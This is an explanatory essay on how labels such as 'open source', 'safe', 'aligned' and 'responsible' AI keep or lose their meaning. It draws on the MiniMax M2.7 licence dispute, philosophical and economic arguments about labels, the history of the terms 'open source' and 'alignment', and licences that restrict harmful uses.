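# How labels such as "open source", "safe", "aligned" and "responsible" AI keep or lose their meaning

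## What a value-laden label is and how it can fail

A value-laden label both describes a thing and expresses approval of it. "Open source", "safe", "aligned" and "responsible" all do this when developers apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). The approval helps to sell products, so sellers want to use the label even for products that do not fit the description.

On 12 April 2026 the Chinese start-up MiniMax announced that its language model M2.7 was "now officially open source", in a post reproduced in King of Computer Media's *MiniMax Officially Open-Sources M2.7* (2026). The model's licence (MiniMax, 2026) bars commercial use without the company's prior written authorisation and bars all military use. The Open Source Initiative's sixth criterion, in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006), forbids a licence from restricting a program's use in any field, and its first example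 is business.

The trade press adopted MiniMax's wording, and CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup MiniMax open-sources self-evolving M2.7 model* (2026) reported an "official open-sourcing". Users who had read the licence objected on the model's page at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A MiniMax representative replied there that the company was trying to balance open-source values with a sustainable business, and that some colleagues had not wanted to release the model at all. The representative conceded that MiniMax should not have called its terms a "modified MIT license", since the MIT licence lets anyone use a program for any purpose, but added that a backlash would strengthen the colleagues who had opposed the release. One user answered: "If you are closed, say it." Both sides had a point, because anyone can download M2.7 and run it at home for free, which is more than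 most companies allow with their best models, but a business needs permission to do the same.

### Licences, source code and the parts of a model

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change. Under copyright, only the owner may copy or change it, so everyone else needs a licence, a document in which the owner grants permissions and sets conditions. The GNU Project, which develops a free operating system, defines free software as software whose licence gives users four freedoms: to run the program, to study and change it, to pass on exact copies, and to pass on modified versions. "Free" refers to liberty, not price.

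Software is open source if its licence meets the ten criteria of the Open Source Definition, which is maintained by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), founded in 1998. Bruce Perens points out in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* that the definition is not itself a licence. It specifies what a licence may contain, so many different licences can meet it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* says that nearly all open source programs are also free software, but that the two terms stand for different values. People can therefore use two labels to recommend almost the same programs for different reasons.

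An AI model has more parts than a program. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers. The developer sets them through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of examples, the training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) counts three components: the data, the weights, and the code that prepares the data and runs the training. Users of a closed model get none of these and use it through the company's service. With open weights, they can download the numbers, run the model on their own machines and train it further on their own data. The OSI reserves "open source AI" for a model whose developer also publishes the code and either the training data or a detailed account of how the developer built the dataset.

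M2.7 falls short of that standard in both the permissions it grants and the materials it provides. Its licence excludes business use, and MiniMax's representative described the release as the weights, a descriptive document and the licence, without mentioning training data or training code. A company could fix either shortfall without fixing the other.

### How the approval outlives the description

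In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described how a word can keep its favourable tone while its meaning changes, a device he called persuasive definition. *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry from CNRS, the French national research organisation, quotes his account in full. The speaker takes a familiar word with both a descriptive meaning and a strong emotional charge, then changes the descriptive meaning, usually by making it more precise "within the boundaries of its customary vagueness", but leaves the charge alone. Listeners who still approve of the word then approve of whatever the new description covers. Stevenson allowed that a speaker may do this without being aware of it.

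In his example, two people discuss a friend. One lists the gaps in the friend's education and reading and concludes that he lacks culture. The other points to the friend's imagination, sensitivity and originality, and calls him more deeply cultured than many educated people. Both speakers admire culture, and the second redefines the word to fit qualities the friend has, so that the admiration will apply to him.

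MiniMax's announcement fits this pattern closely. Readers admire open source because of what it has let them do with software. When the term is applied to a model that they may download but not use at work, the admiration carries over even though part of the reason for it is gone. A seller can do this more easily with "safe" than with "open source", because Stevenson's device depends on vagueness and the ten published criteria for open source make that term less vague.

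The CNRS entry also replies to Stevenson that the first speaker was using a definition too, an older one that excluded the friend, and that Stevenson treated it as the plain truth only because it was traditional. Dictionaries later added the wider sense of "culture". So in any dispute over a label, a new definition is not wrong just because it suits its author. It deserves suspicion when the author has written it to fit a product chosen in advance, but even then someone has to examine the reasons given for it.

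### Why dispute alone does not empty a word

People have long argued about what "democracy" and "art" mean without either word becoming meaningless. The philosopher W. B. Gallie tried to explain how this is possible in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), starting with two disagreements about a painting. If two people disagree over whether it is in oils or tempera, they agree about what the words mean and can settle the matter by examining the paint. If they disagree over whether it is a work of art, they may agree on every fact about the canvas and still differ, because each has a different idea of what the term requires. Gallie argued that disputes of the second kind can go on without end and still be "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

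Gallie gave five conditions for an essentially contested concept. People use it to credit somebody with an achievement, the achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders. What counts as the achievement may change with circumstances in ways nobody can specify in advance. Finally, each party knows that others use the word differently and has some grasp of their criteria. Democracy is one of his examples, since some people put the power to remove a government first, others equal access to office, and others continuous participation by citizens.

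Gallie added two more conditions because these five do not rule out confusion, in which two groups use one word for two different things and wrongly think they disagree. All parties must trace their use of the word back to an original example whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry sustains or improves that example's achievement.

The M2.7 case involves both kinds of dispute. Whether the licence excludes business is like the question about oil paint, and anyone can settle it by reading one page. Whether an open source model must come with its training data is closer to the question about art. Data, weights and code all contribute to what people value in openness, the parties rank them differently, and most parties look back to the same tradition of free software. A written definition turns many particular cases into disputes of the first kind, though it does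 not end the second kind.

"Safe" easily meets Gallie's early conditions. A safe model might be one that refuses to help criminals, stays reliable in unfamiliar situations, or never acts against the people in charge of it, and reasonable people rank these differently. His condition that users appeal to a common example is harder to meet, because no AI system has the standing in arguments about safety that the French Revolution has in arguments about democracy. Some disputes over "safe AI" may therefore be confusions about what the word means. If a developer means that the model turns down dangerous requests and a critic means that it would not deceive its operators, they would be clearer using a different term for each.

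Gallie himself called his defence of endless dispute "conditional in the extreme". Rivalry over a word can frustrate the activity the word was meant to encourage, or do more harm than good. That caution matters more in a market than in an academic debate. A hospital that has to decide this month whether to install a system cannot wait for the argument to end. It needs a meaning of "safe" that is fixed for that purpose, even if the people who fixed it expect to revise it.

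### Stretching, contest, capture and collapse

Four different things can happen to a value-laden label, and complaints about misuse tend to run them together.

Stretching means applying a label to more kinds of things, or to weaker cases, than before. Calling any AI model "open source" stretches the label to a new kind of thing, because the definition was written for programs. MiniMax stretched it to a weaker case by using it for license terms that exclude business use. Stretching can be sensible, since a label that never stretched would soon cover only old products. It can also be a sales technique, as in safetywashing, which means presenting work or products as contributing more to AI safety than they do.

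A contest is an open dispute, argued with reasons, over what the label should require. It takes more than one party, whereas a company can stretch a word by itself without saying so. The exchange at Hugging Face became a small contest once the representative gave reasons and asked users which clauses were obstacles for them.

A label is captured when those who profit from it control what people take it to mean. They can do this without changing the wording if they decide which products count. Capture can also make a label stricter, since established firms could write a standard that only they can afford to meet. MiniMax stretched "open source" but did not capture it, because users held the company to a meaning that it had not written and could not change.

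A label has collapsed when products that carry it are no more likely to meet its standard than products that don't. Suppose that 60 of every 100 models labelled safe meet the standard, compared with 20 of every 100 without the label. The label is unreliable but still informative. If the figure is 40 in both groups, a buyer learns nothing from the label. A label can collapse without capture if many sellers each stretch its meaning a little. A contest over a label's meaning can last for generations without causing collapse.

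### How false labels drive out honest sellers

Ordinary self-interest can cause collapse without anyone intending it, as George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) using the example of used cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). The seller knows how good the car is and the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, which reflects average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. Average quality drops, the price follows, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw.

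In Akerlof's formal version, car quality is spread evenly between 0 and 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price *p* up to 2, only owners of cars with quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, less than the price. So no car sells at any price, although every car is worth more to the buyers than to its owner.

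The same reasoning applies to a label. Suppose, using invented numbers, that buyers value a safe product at 100 and an ordinary one at 60, and that a safe product costs 85 to make and an ordinary one 50. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, but they know roughly what share of labelled products are genuine, and they pay what a labelled product is worth to them on average.

| Labelled products that are really safe | Price buyers pay | Honest maker's profit per sale | False labeller's profit per sale |
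|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 15 | 50 |
| 75% | 90 | 5 | 40 |
| 62.5% | 85 | 0 | 35 |
| 50% | 80 | −5 | 30 |
| 0% | 60 | −25 | 10 |

If half of the labelled products are ordinary, buyers pay 80, halfway between 60 and 100. Honest makers lose 5 on each sale and leave. Only ordinary products then carry the label, so the price falls to 60 and the label has lost its meaning. Honest makers start losing money before half the labels are false, once more than three in eight are false and the price drops below 85. Nothing in the market stops false labelling before that point, because an ordinary product earns 10 without the label and more with it as long as any buyer pays extra for the label. A label is also more fragile when its standard costs more to meet. If a safe product cost 95 to make, honest makers would lose money once more than one in eight labels was false.

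Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money buyers are cheated out of and the honest trade that no longer takes place. In this example, buyers who would pay more than 85 for a safe product can no longer find one, because no seller can prove that theirs is safe.

The arithmetic is simpler than any real market. Some buyers can inspect what they buy, some makers keep to a standard out of conviction, and buyers may take years to notice that a label has become unreliable, which keeps false labelling profitable for longer. The pressure is still real, and MiniMax complained of it. Its representative defended the commercial restriction by saying that other companies were hosting poor versions of MiniMax's models under the models' names. The representative said that users blamed MiniMax for the results and that the hosts who did the work properly "get drowned out in the noise".

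### The price of a false claim

Akerlof listed institutions that counteract the decline in quality. A guarantee moves the risk from buyer to seller. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by refusing to buy anything that bears it. Licensing certifies that people such as doctors and barbers have a certain level of skill. He also warned that such institutions concentrate power, which has ill effects of its own. A label can be captured this way, because whoever has the power to deny it to cheats can also deny it to competitors.

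All of these remedies work by making a false claim cost the seller more than it brings in. Where buyers fully believe the label, an ordinary product sells for 100 with it and 60 without it, so the false label gains the seller 40 a unit. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the penalty must exceed 200 a unit to outweigh that gain, because the seller expects to pay only a fifth of it. In general, the penalty must exceed the gain divided by the chance of being caught, which is 80 at a 50% chance and 800 at 5%. The penalty includes everything that exposure costs the seller, including fines, refunds and lost customers.

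The gain from cheating is largest when everyone believes the label, so enforcement has to be strongest then, even though the need for it is hardest to see. Once half of the labels are false, the gain falls to 20 and a penalty just above 100 would deter cheating, but by then honest makers are already selling at a loss.

### Why buyers cannot check safety for themselves

The retaliation that Akerlof had in mind depends on the customer finding out how good the product is. Economists sort goods by when that happens, and *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives everyday examples. Clothes are a search good because buyers inspect them before paying, while wine is an experience good because buyers learn its quality by drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer may not know even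 afterwards. Car repair is a standard example, because even when the car runs, the owner can't tell whether it needed the new part.

The terms of a licence are close to a search good. The objections to M2.7 were based on licence terms that anyone could read before downloading the model. Safety is a credence good, partly because serious failures are rare. Suppose that one model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses and another once in 100,000. Over 1,000 uses, a customer of the worse model has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, and a customer of the better one about 99%. Nearly everyone in both groups is satisfied, so a customer's satisfaction is almost no evidence of which model they bought. The harm may also fall on somebody else without the buyer hearing of it, as when a stranger uses the model to commit fraud.

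Looking inside the product only partly helps. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that users who have only a model's weights cannot fully establish why it gave a certain answer or whether to trust it, because they lack the training code and data. The OSI has a stake in this argument because it maintains the stricter label, but some research would have been impossible with the weights alone. Researchers working with Olmo, a language model that the institute Ai2 released with its full training data and copies saved at intervals during training, inserted new information into the data and watched the model memorise or forget it. Few customers could repeat this work, which requires specialists.

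Rare failures and hidden causes both lower the chance that anyone will expose a false claim of safety. If that chance is 2%, the penalty in the example has to exceed 2,000 a unit, twenty times the price of the product. A seller with many customers would go bankrupt before paying that much, and raising the fine beyond what the seller can pay adds no deterrence. The remaining option is to raise the chance of detection, which requires someone other than the buyer to check the claim.

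## Choosing the word: "free", "open source", "AI safety" and "alignment"

Listeners bring their own associations to any word chosen as a label. In 1998 a group of programmers who had been promoting "free software" to companies began calling it "open source", although the programs and their licences stayed the same. In 2014 researchers who feared that very capable AI could do great harm made a similar change, from "Friendly AI" to "alignment". Both groups thought the old term gave outsiders the wrong idea.

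### "Free" heard as a price

Richard Stallman resigned from MIT's AI Lab to write the GNU operating system. In *The GNU Manifesto*, Stallman (1985) wrote that he wanted to "give it away free to everyone who can use it". He meant that nobody would have to pay for permission to use GNU, but many readers thought he meant that copies should cost little or nothing. He admitted in a later footnote that the wording was "careless".

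The GNU Project's *Richard Stallman at the First Hackers Conference in 1984* dates Stallman's first public distinction between freedom and price to November 1984, though none of the remarks it quotes makes the distinction explicitly. By February 1986 he was making it explicitly in *GNU's Bulletin* (1986), the newsletter of the Free Software Foundation, the charity that supported GNU. He wrote that the word "free" in the foundation's name "does not refer to price; it refers to freedom". Yet an article in the same issue, on how to get the text editor Emacs, tells readers that "Although Emacs itself is free, our distribution service is not", where "free" can only mean free of charge. Since the movement's own newsletter used the word in both senses, it is understandable that outsiders took it in the ordinary one.

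### Peterson's proposal

In late 1997 Christine Peterson was executive director of the Foresight Institute, a think tank concerned with nanotechnology and AI, which held weekly meetings on computer security. People there saw free software as a promising way to make programs more secure and wanted to promote it. Peterson (2018), in *How I coined the term 'open source'*, recalls that newcomers always assumed "free" referred to price. The usual explanation, "free as in freedom, not free as in beer", she says, shifted the conversation from software to the cost of a drink. In the first week of February 1998 she settled on "open source software". A friend in marketing objected that "open" was already overused, and she agreed in theory but had no better term.

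Netscape had announced in January that it would publish the source code of its web browser, which was losing ground to Microsoft's. Promoters of free software met at VA Research, a Californian computer company, to decide how to use the attention this drew. Peterson was not a programmer and doubted that the others would accept a new term from her. Todd Anderson, a programmer who liked the term, deliberately used it while discussing something else, and a few minutes later another person used it, apparently without noticing. When the group discussed names near the end, Eric Raymond, a programmer whose essays had influenced Netscape, listed "free software", "open source" and "sourceware" as the main options and backed "open source". Naming took up about a tenth of Peterson's notes. By the end of the month, Netscape and the publisher O'Reilly & Associates were using the term.

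### Confusion or politics

Peterson insists that the problem with the term "free software" was confusion. "No political issues were raised regarding the free software term," she writes of the Foresight meetings. In its official history, the Open Source Initiative (2006) says the people at the February meeting also wanted to set their approach apart from the "philosophically- and politically-focused label" then in use.

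Both accounts date from years later, and people have misremembered some smaller details. Peterson says the meeting was on 5 February, while the OSI says it was on 3 February. Raymond's 1998 history of the campaign, which survives as Tech Insider's *History of the Open Source effort*, gives both dates on one page. The Foresight Institute's anniversary essay, *1998*, dates the coinage to 1997, which contradicts Peterson's account. Readers of her article also pointed out that the software company Caldera had announced an "Open Source Code Model" in 1996.

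Raymond's writing from the time is a better guide to the reasons. In *Helping Netscape Make History*, Raymond (1998) objected to "free software" because the word "free" was ambiguous and because it "makes a lot of corporate types nervous". In his history of the campaign, he wrote more bluntly of a decision to "dump the confrontational attitude" that went with the old name. By 2000 he had ranked the reasons, writing in *The Origins of 'Open Source'* that the ambiguity had caused serious problems but that most of the damage came from an association with communism and hostility to intellectual property. He knew that this association was unfair to Stallman's foundation, but he thought the unfairness made no difference because managers and journalists believed it.

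Peterson and Raymond can both be right, since she coined the term and he campaigned for it. A commenter on her article who is evidently Raymond fully endorses her account and praises her term as "ideologically neutral". Raymond's list of options also suggests that clarity was not the only aim. Both new names on it referred to source code rather than freedom. Another reader of the article proposed "libre", which would have removed the confusion over price and kept the claim about liberty.

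### What Stallman thought the new word left out

Raymond reported in early 1998 that Stallman had agreed to use the new term, provided that its definition would not weaken the guidelines it came from, but Stallman soon changed his mind. One reason he gave in the GNU Project's *Why "Free Software" is better than "Open Source"* was clarity, which is also Peterson's ground for defending the change. "Open source" naturally means that you can look at the source code, which is a much weaker condition than being allowed to change and share it. The novelist Neal Stephenson and the state of Kansas both published definitions close to this weaker meaning. Stallman argued that someone who has grasped "free speech, not free beer" will not misunderstand "free" again, but that no short phrase corrects the natural reading of "open source".

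Hartmut Pilch, a translator, also heard the term that way. Heim (1998) welcomed Raymond's proposal in *"Open source" instead of "free"*, posted to an internet discussion group on 13 February. A day later Pilch replied that what Raymond called "open source" corresponded to "published" software, not free software.

Stallman's main objection to "open source" was ethical. Its advocates recommended it because a program improves faster when more people can read and correct it, but Stallman held that users deserve freedom whether or not the program gets better. He described a software executive who told a trade show in late 1998 that his company would never make its product open source, but might try "internal" open source and let its support staff see the code to fix bugs. Audience members told Stallman that the executive had missed the point. Stallman thought the executive had understood open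 source completely, since a company can get part of the practical benefit by opening code to its own employees. In Stallman's view, the executive had missed the users' freedom, a subject that the promoters of "open source" had designed their term to avoid.

Stallman also predicted that users drawn by a practical advantage would leave when a proprietary program offered a bigger one, unless they had learned to value freedom for its own sake. He noticed that companies whose products were mostly proprietary liked to present themselves as "open source companies" but did not use "free software" in the same way, perhaps because it sounded too idealistic. If he was right, businesses' discomfort with "free software" also protected the term's meaning.

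In *Shut Up And Show Them The Code*, Raymond (1999) granted that open source advocates avoided talk of freedom, but denied that they had rejected the principle. The OSI took no position on Stallman's goals and was open to people who shared them. Its website described open source as "a marketing program for free software". Raymond objected to Stallman's way of persuading people. The language of users' rights, he wrote, "simply does not persuade anybody but us", and had failed for fifteen years. In the fourteen months since the name change, he said, the press had stopped dismissing the software and begun praising it, and large companies were eager to contribute.

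Bruce Perens, who founded the OSI with Raymond, agreed that the campaign had won attention, but he saw the new name as only a first stage, meant to introduce outsiders to free software. In *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, Perens (1999) complained that open source had played down the freedoms and announced that he would carry on independently of the OSI. His experience shows that the two-stage plan is difficult, because people who come for the practical benefits have no obligation to stay for the ethics, and colleagues who are succeeding with the first stage may see no need for a second.

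### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI used "Friendly" to mean that an AI system's actions would benefit people and not harm them, however its builders achieved this. As with "free", the word's everyday meaning caused confusion. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, recalls that the name made the whole problem sound like giving a machine good values. MIRI's staff also had in mind measures such as limiting a machine's abilities or confining it. They wanted a more neutral word with less meaning of its own.

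In Bensinger's account, MIRI and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, were both looking for a replacement in 2014. Neither liked "the control problem", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for it. Russell suggested "alignment", and both began using it publicly. According to a recollection from MIRI's side in the online discussion *When was the term AI alignment coined*, MIRI avoided Russell's longer phrase, "value alignment", so that people would not think that learning human values was the whole task.

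Another participant in that discussion asked Russell at an event, and Russell said he had not coined the name. MIRI's version could still be true, because Russell may have suggested a phrase that somebody else had invented. In a separate discussion, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, a contributor pointed to a little-cited 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter.

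Documents from 2014 support the date. MIRI's staff still wrote "Friendly AI" in drafts of a research plan on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. Russell's essay for Edge, a website for short pieces by scientists, also appeared in November. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from a Cambridge centre that studies risks of human extinction, reported on the essay on 8 December. FHI, an Oxford institute with similar interests, quoted the passage in which Russell called for AI that is "provably aligned with human values" and named "the value alignment problem". The dates don't establish who influenced whom, because MIRI's switch and Russell's essay came so close together and MIRI's staff had already used "aligned" in passing.

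MIRI's wish for a neutral word is harder to document. The closest text is *AI alignment*, an entry that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote for the reference site Arbital. He objected that "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if somebody had to wrestle with a rocket already pointing the wrong way. This fits Bensinger's account. But Yudkowsky also rejected "AI safety", because it made the work sound like an addition to AI when it ought to be part of building the system. He pointed out that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" for bridges that do not fall down. He wanted a gentler tone, but he also wanted the name to express a claim about how people should build AI, which is hard to do with a word that MIRI liked for having little content.

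### "AI safety" and self-driving cars

Other people with the same fears did adopt "AI safety". David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director of the UK government's AI safety institute, dates this to about 2015. He thinks they wanted to make concern about human extinction respectable, so they grouped it under the same term as ordinary engineering worries, such as how to stop self-driving cars from crashing.

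By late 2014 Russell, a leading researcher, was also presenting the distant danger and the everyday one as a single problem, though he called it "value alignment". In the 2014 essay he argued that researchers would have to solve this problem "even for relatively unintelligent AI systems". In another piece for Edge he gave two reasons to study it: a possible threat to the human species, and the "much more immediate reason" that household robots and self-driving cars will need to share many human values. Nothing in either passage suggests that he included the everyday cases to make the work seem respectable. Krueger may still be right about other people's motives, since those who broaden a term for that reason seldom say so in print.

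Krueger also remembers that the broader term let him work alongside people who did not share the fear that had led his circle to the field. Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the institute, called himself an AI safety researcher but did not describe his subject as extinction.

A word can quickly become more or less respectable. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "alignment" had overtaken "AI safety" and was the more specific term for work on preventing extinction. More recently, a researcher assured him that they worked only on alignment and had nothing to do with the wilder ideas about safety. Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. A contributor to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* who teaches undergraduates at Smith College preferred "AI safety" to "alignment" because newcomers understand it far more easily.

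### Did the neutral word win the allies?

A group that chooses a broad, neutral word hopes to attract people who would refuse a narrower one, but using the broad word commits those people to less.

The loss of commitment is easier to establish because people put it in writing. Raymond stated that the OSI had no position on Stallman's goals, so a company could adopt open source without committing to them, though it still had to give users nearly the same permissions. In *Two Bits*, a history of free software, Kelty (2008) found that the two camps used the same licences, tools and methods while they argued fiercely about the reasons. The AI researchers had no common written standard to hold their practice together, and they lost some of their agreement on what the work itself was. Russell used "alignment" for giving machines goals that defer to people, MIRI used it for any technical means of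 getting good results, and it took them some time to discover the difference.

The evidence that the neutral word brought in the allies is much weaker. Raymond compares the years before the change with the months after it, and much else happened in those months. Netscape's decision, the campaign's most important early success, came before the new name existed. Kelty traces it partly to Frank Hecker, a sales manager who circulated an internal paper arguing that source code could be a product. Linux, a free operating system, and Apache, a free program for running websites, were already spreading. The stock market was booming, and in December 1999 shares in VA Linux, which sold computers with Linux installed, rose 700% on their first day of trading.

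The promoters changed their pitch along with the word. They talked about reliability and cost, and aimed at the chief executives of the largest American companies and the newspapers those executives read. That pitch might have worked under another name, such as "Sourceware", which would have been just as free of old associations.

In his 1998 history, Raymond cited a count of American newspaper and magazine articles that mentioned "open source" in connection with software. The count rose steadily from zero in January 1998, with a peak in April when Netscape released its code. But because it started at zero, it could only rise. Raymond also reported that use of "free software" was declining at the same time, so some of the increase came from writers using a new term for the same subject. A count of articles using either term would have been more informative.

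Promoters of the term "open source" have given different estimates of its success. In the Open Source Initiative's *OSI Launch* (2007), a copy of the announcement from November 1998, Raymond claimed that the campaign had "almost completely turned around" the bad image of free software. The Open Source Initiative's *Should we celebrate the anniversary of open source?* (2018) was more cautious, suggesting only that a pitch based on liberty would "possibly derail" adoption by business. Stallman's testimony is more persuasive, because he had good reason to deny the success. He conceded that the approach had "proved effective, in its own terms" and that many people were switching to free software for practical reasons. However, he was referring to the decision to keep quiet about ethics, and the new term was only one part of that.

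The evidence for "alignment" is thinner still. The word did spread. An AI Alignment Forum opened in July 2018, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, came to use the term for their own research. But Paul Christiano, an influential researcher who renamed his blog from "AI Control" to "AI Alignment", has explained that he had no strong feelings about the name and followed the consensus in an email discussion. He would have had the same reason to adopt any word his colleagues agreed on, neutral or not. Russell went back to "the problem of control" in the subtitle of his 2019 book, apparently unworried that it might sound adversarial.

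Researchers cannot know what would have happened if the 1998 meeting had kept "free software", but they could test how the name affects first impressions. They could show managers the same licence, labelled at random as "free software" or "open source", and ask whether they would let their company use the program. A clear preference for "open source" would support Raymond's view of first impressions, though it would not settle Stallman's prediction about which users stay when a better offer comes along. The broader name plausibly gained allies, but so far only the loss of commitment is documented. People who choose a broad term can limit that loss by writing down what it requires, as Raymond and Perens did within weeks of the meeting.

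## Writing a definition that a product can fail

A definition protects a label only if some products fail it. "Software that respects its users" would exclude nothing, because every company believes its own software does this. The programmers who defined "free software" and "open source" wrote conditions specific enough that a stranger can read a licence and say whether it meets each one.

### Four freedoms and ten criteria

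The GNU Project numbers its four freedoms from zero. Freedom 0 is the freedom to run the program as you wish, for any purpose, and freedoms 1 to 3 cover changing and sharing it. Around 1990 the list had only three freedoms, numbered from 1. The project then realised that it also had to state the freedom to run the program, and put that freedom first because it was the most basic.

A program is nonfree if its users lack any one of these freedoms. Over the years the GNU Project has added details that stop developers from granting a freedom in name only. Users must get the source code in the form that programmers prefer to work on, so deliberately scrambled code does not count. If a device runs its manufacturer's modified versions of a program but blocks the owner's, the copy on that device is nonfree even if its source code is free. A licence that forbids commercial use also fails, because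 freedom 0 lets users run the program for any purpose, whatever the developer intended.

The Open Source Definition began as a set of rules for Debian, a volunteer project that assembles an operating system from programs by many authors and has to decide which of them count as free. Bruce Perens drafted the Debian Free Software Guidelines, and other developers refined them in a month-long email discussion in June 1997. The project adopted them on 5 July as part of its social contract. Debian (2022) gives this history with the contract's current version. Perens later removed the references to Debian to make the Open Source Definition, which now has ten criteria.

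| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Free redistribution | Anyone may sell or give away the program as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty. |
| 2. Source code | The program comes with readable source code, or with an easy and cheap way to get it. |
| 3. Derived works | Anyone may change the program and distribute the result under the same terms. |
| 4. Integrity of the author's source code | The licence may make people publish changes separately from the original or under another name, but it must let them distribute the changed program. |
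| 5. No discrimination against persons or groups | The licence excludes nobody. |
| 6. No discrimination against fields of endeavour | The licence excludes no area of use, such as business or genetic research. |
| 7. Distribution of licence | Everyone who receives a copy has the same rights, without signing anything further. |
| 8. Not specific to a product | The rights still apply when somebody takes the program out of the collection it came in. |
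| 9. No restriction on other software | The licence sets no conditions for unrelated programs supplied alongside. |
| 10. Technology-neutral | No term depends on a particular technology, such as a button that users must click to accept. |

Several criteria in the Open Source Definition close specific loopholes. The seventh, for example, stops a developer from offering code freely and then demanding a non-disclosure agreement. The fourth is a concession to authors who fear that other people's changes will circulate under their names and harm their reputations. Debian calls its own version of that rule a compromise and encourages authors not to use it.

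### Why strangers reach the same verdict

Almost all of these criteria apply to the licence, a public document that reads the same for everybody, so checking them doesn't require running the program, trusting its author or predicting what the program will do. The criteria also concern particular permissions rather than overall merit, so a licence that bars business use fails however generous its other terms are and however good the program is.

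About a year after the definition appeared, Perens acknowledged in *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* that people had found minor ambiguities in it, but he held off revising it so that people could rely on it.

Organisations still disagree about some licences. Debian's guidelines give the Artistic License as an example of a free licence, but Trisquel, another free operating system, lists version 1.0 of it as nonfree in *Licenses and compatibility*. The GNU Project considers the spirit of its criteria as well as their wording, and rejects unconscionable restrictions even if it did not foresee them.

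The Anti-996 License is another difficult case. Written in protest against working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, it requires users to obey labour law. In *Good and not Evil*, Meeker (2019), a technology licensing lawyer, judged that it came closer to the Open Source Definition than other licences of its kind. Nobody submitted it to the OSI, so the OSI never ruled on it.

According to *Against Software Tyranny*, by the Free Software Foundation's Latin American counterpart (FSFLA), the tests for free software and open source differ only in "a few accidental exceptions". The two camps intended their tests to agree, but they have quarrelled for decades about much else. If the verdicts depended heavily on the judge's opinions, they would have drifted apart.

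### "Good, not Evil"

JSON is a widely used format for passing data between servers and web pages. The licence for its software, dated 2002 and reproduced in SPDX's *JSON License*, grants the usual open source permissions and adds one sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil."

That sentence breaks the sixth criterion. It bars use in any field of endeavour that counts as evil without naming those fields, so an arms manufacturer, a casino or a slaughterhouse cannot tell whether it has permission. In a comment that Meeker quotes, the Free Software Foundation found that the sentence conflicts with freedom 0. The foundation thought a court might refuse to enforce it, "but we cannot presume that".

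The sentence is useless as a rule for users. In *Oracle Java Mission Control (JMC) became open-source May 2018*, a message to the OSI's licence discussion list, Cowan (2018) called it "unenforceable and meaningless" because nobody believes that they serve evil. Meeker also thought it had caused little practical trouble, since most users could convince themselves that they complied.

The licence, however, is easy to judge. *RFC on MBF* (2012), a discussion on a Debian mailing list, records that a developer had filed bug reports against every package containing the sentence. Participants considered asking its author, Douglas Crockford, to change the licence, but he had apparently refused once before. Debian has since automated the check with a tool, described in *license-problem-json-evil*, that reports an error for any source file under this licence. The check doesn't require a definition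 of evil because it only has to find the clause.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL, list the uses they forbid instead of banning "evil". The licence for BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research project, lets people modify and share the model but forbids them to use it to break the law, spread verifiably false information or predict whether somebody will commit a crime. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) sorts 77 clauses from seven such licences into 22 kinds of restriction. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and lawbreaking, but only some covered medicine or weapons.

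These rules improve on the JSON licence because users can tell when they have broken one. They still fail the Open Source Definition because crime prediction and medical advice are fields of endeavour. Freedom 0 covers any purpose, so it rules out a ban on harassment too, even though a lawyer might argue that harassment is not a "field". McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, favour these licences but call it "obvious" that such restrictions contradict the four freedoms. The OSI's 2024 definition of open source AI also upholds those freedoms.

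A model under one of these licences cannot be open source, because an open source licence cannot forbid harmful uses. If "responsible" means having such restrictions, no model can be both "responsible" and "open source". Promoters nevertheless call one family of the licences OpenRAIL. OpenRAIL licences allow unlimited use, modification and sharing, apart from the forbidden uses. McDuff and colleagues explain that the word "open" mattered to developers who wanted people to treat their work much like open source code. This is a looser sense of "open", but anyone can read the licence to see which uses it forbids.

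*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued for licences that restrict how a model is used. People can apply a model in ways far removed from what its developers intended. Ethical guidelines are not enforceable, legislation is slow, and some developers do not want to withhold their work. A licence gives developers a legal claim against people who misuse the model. Contractor and colleagues also expected the restrictions to deter misuse without lawsuits, because large organisations have lawyers check the terms of software before deploying it.

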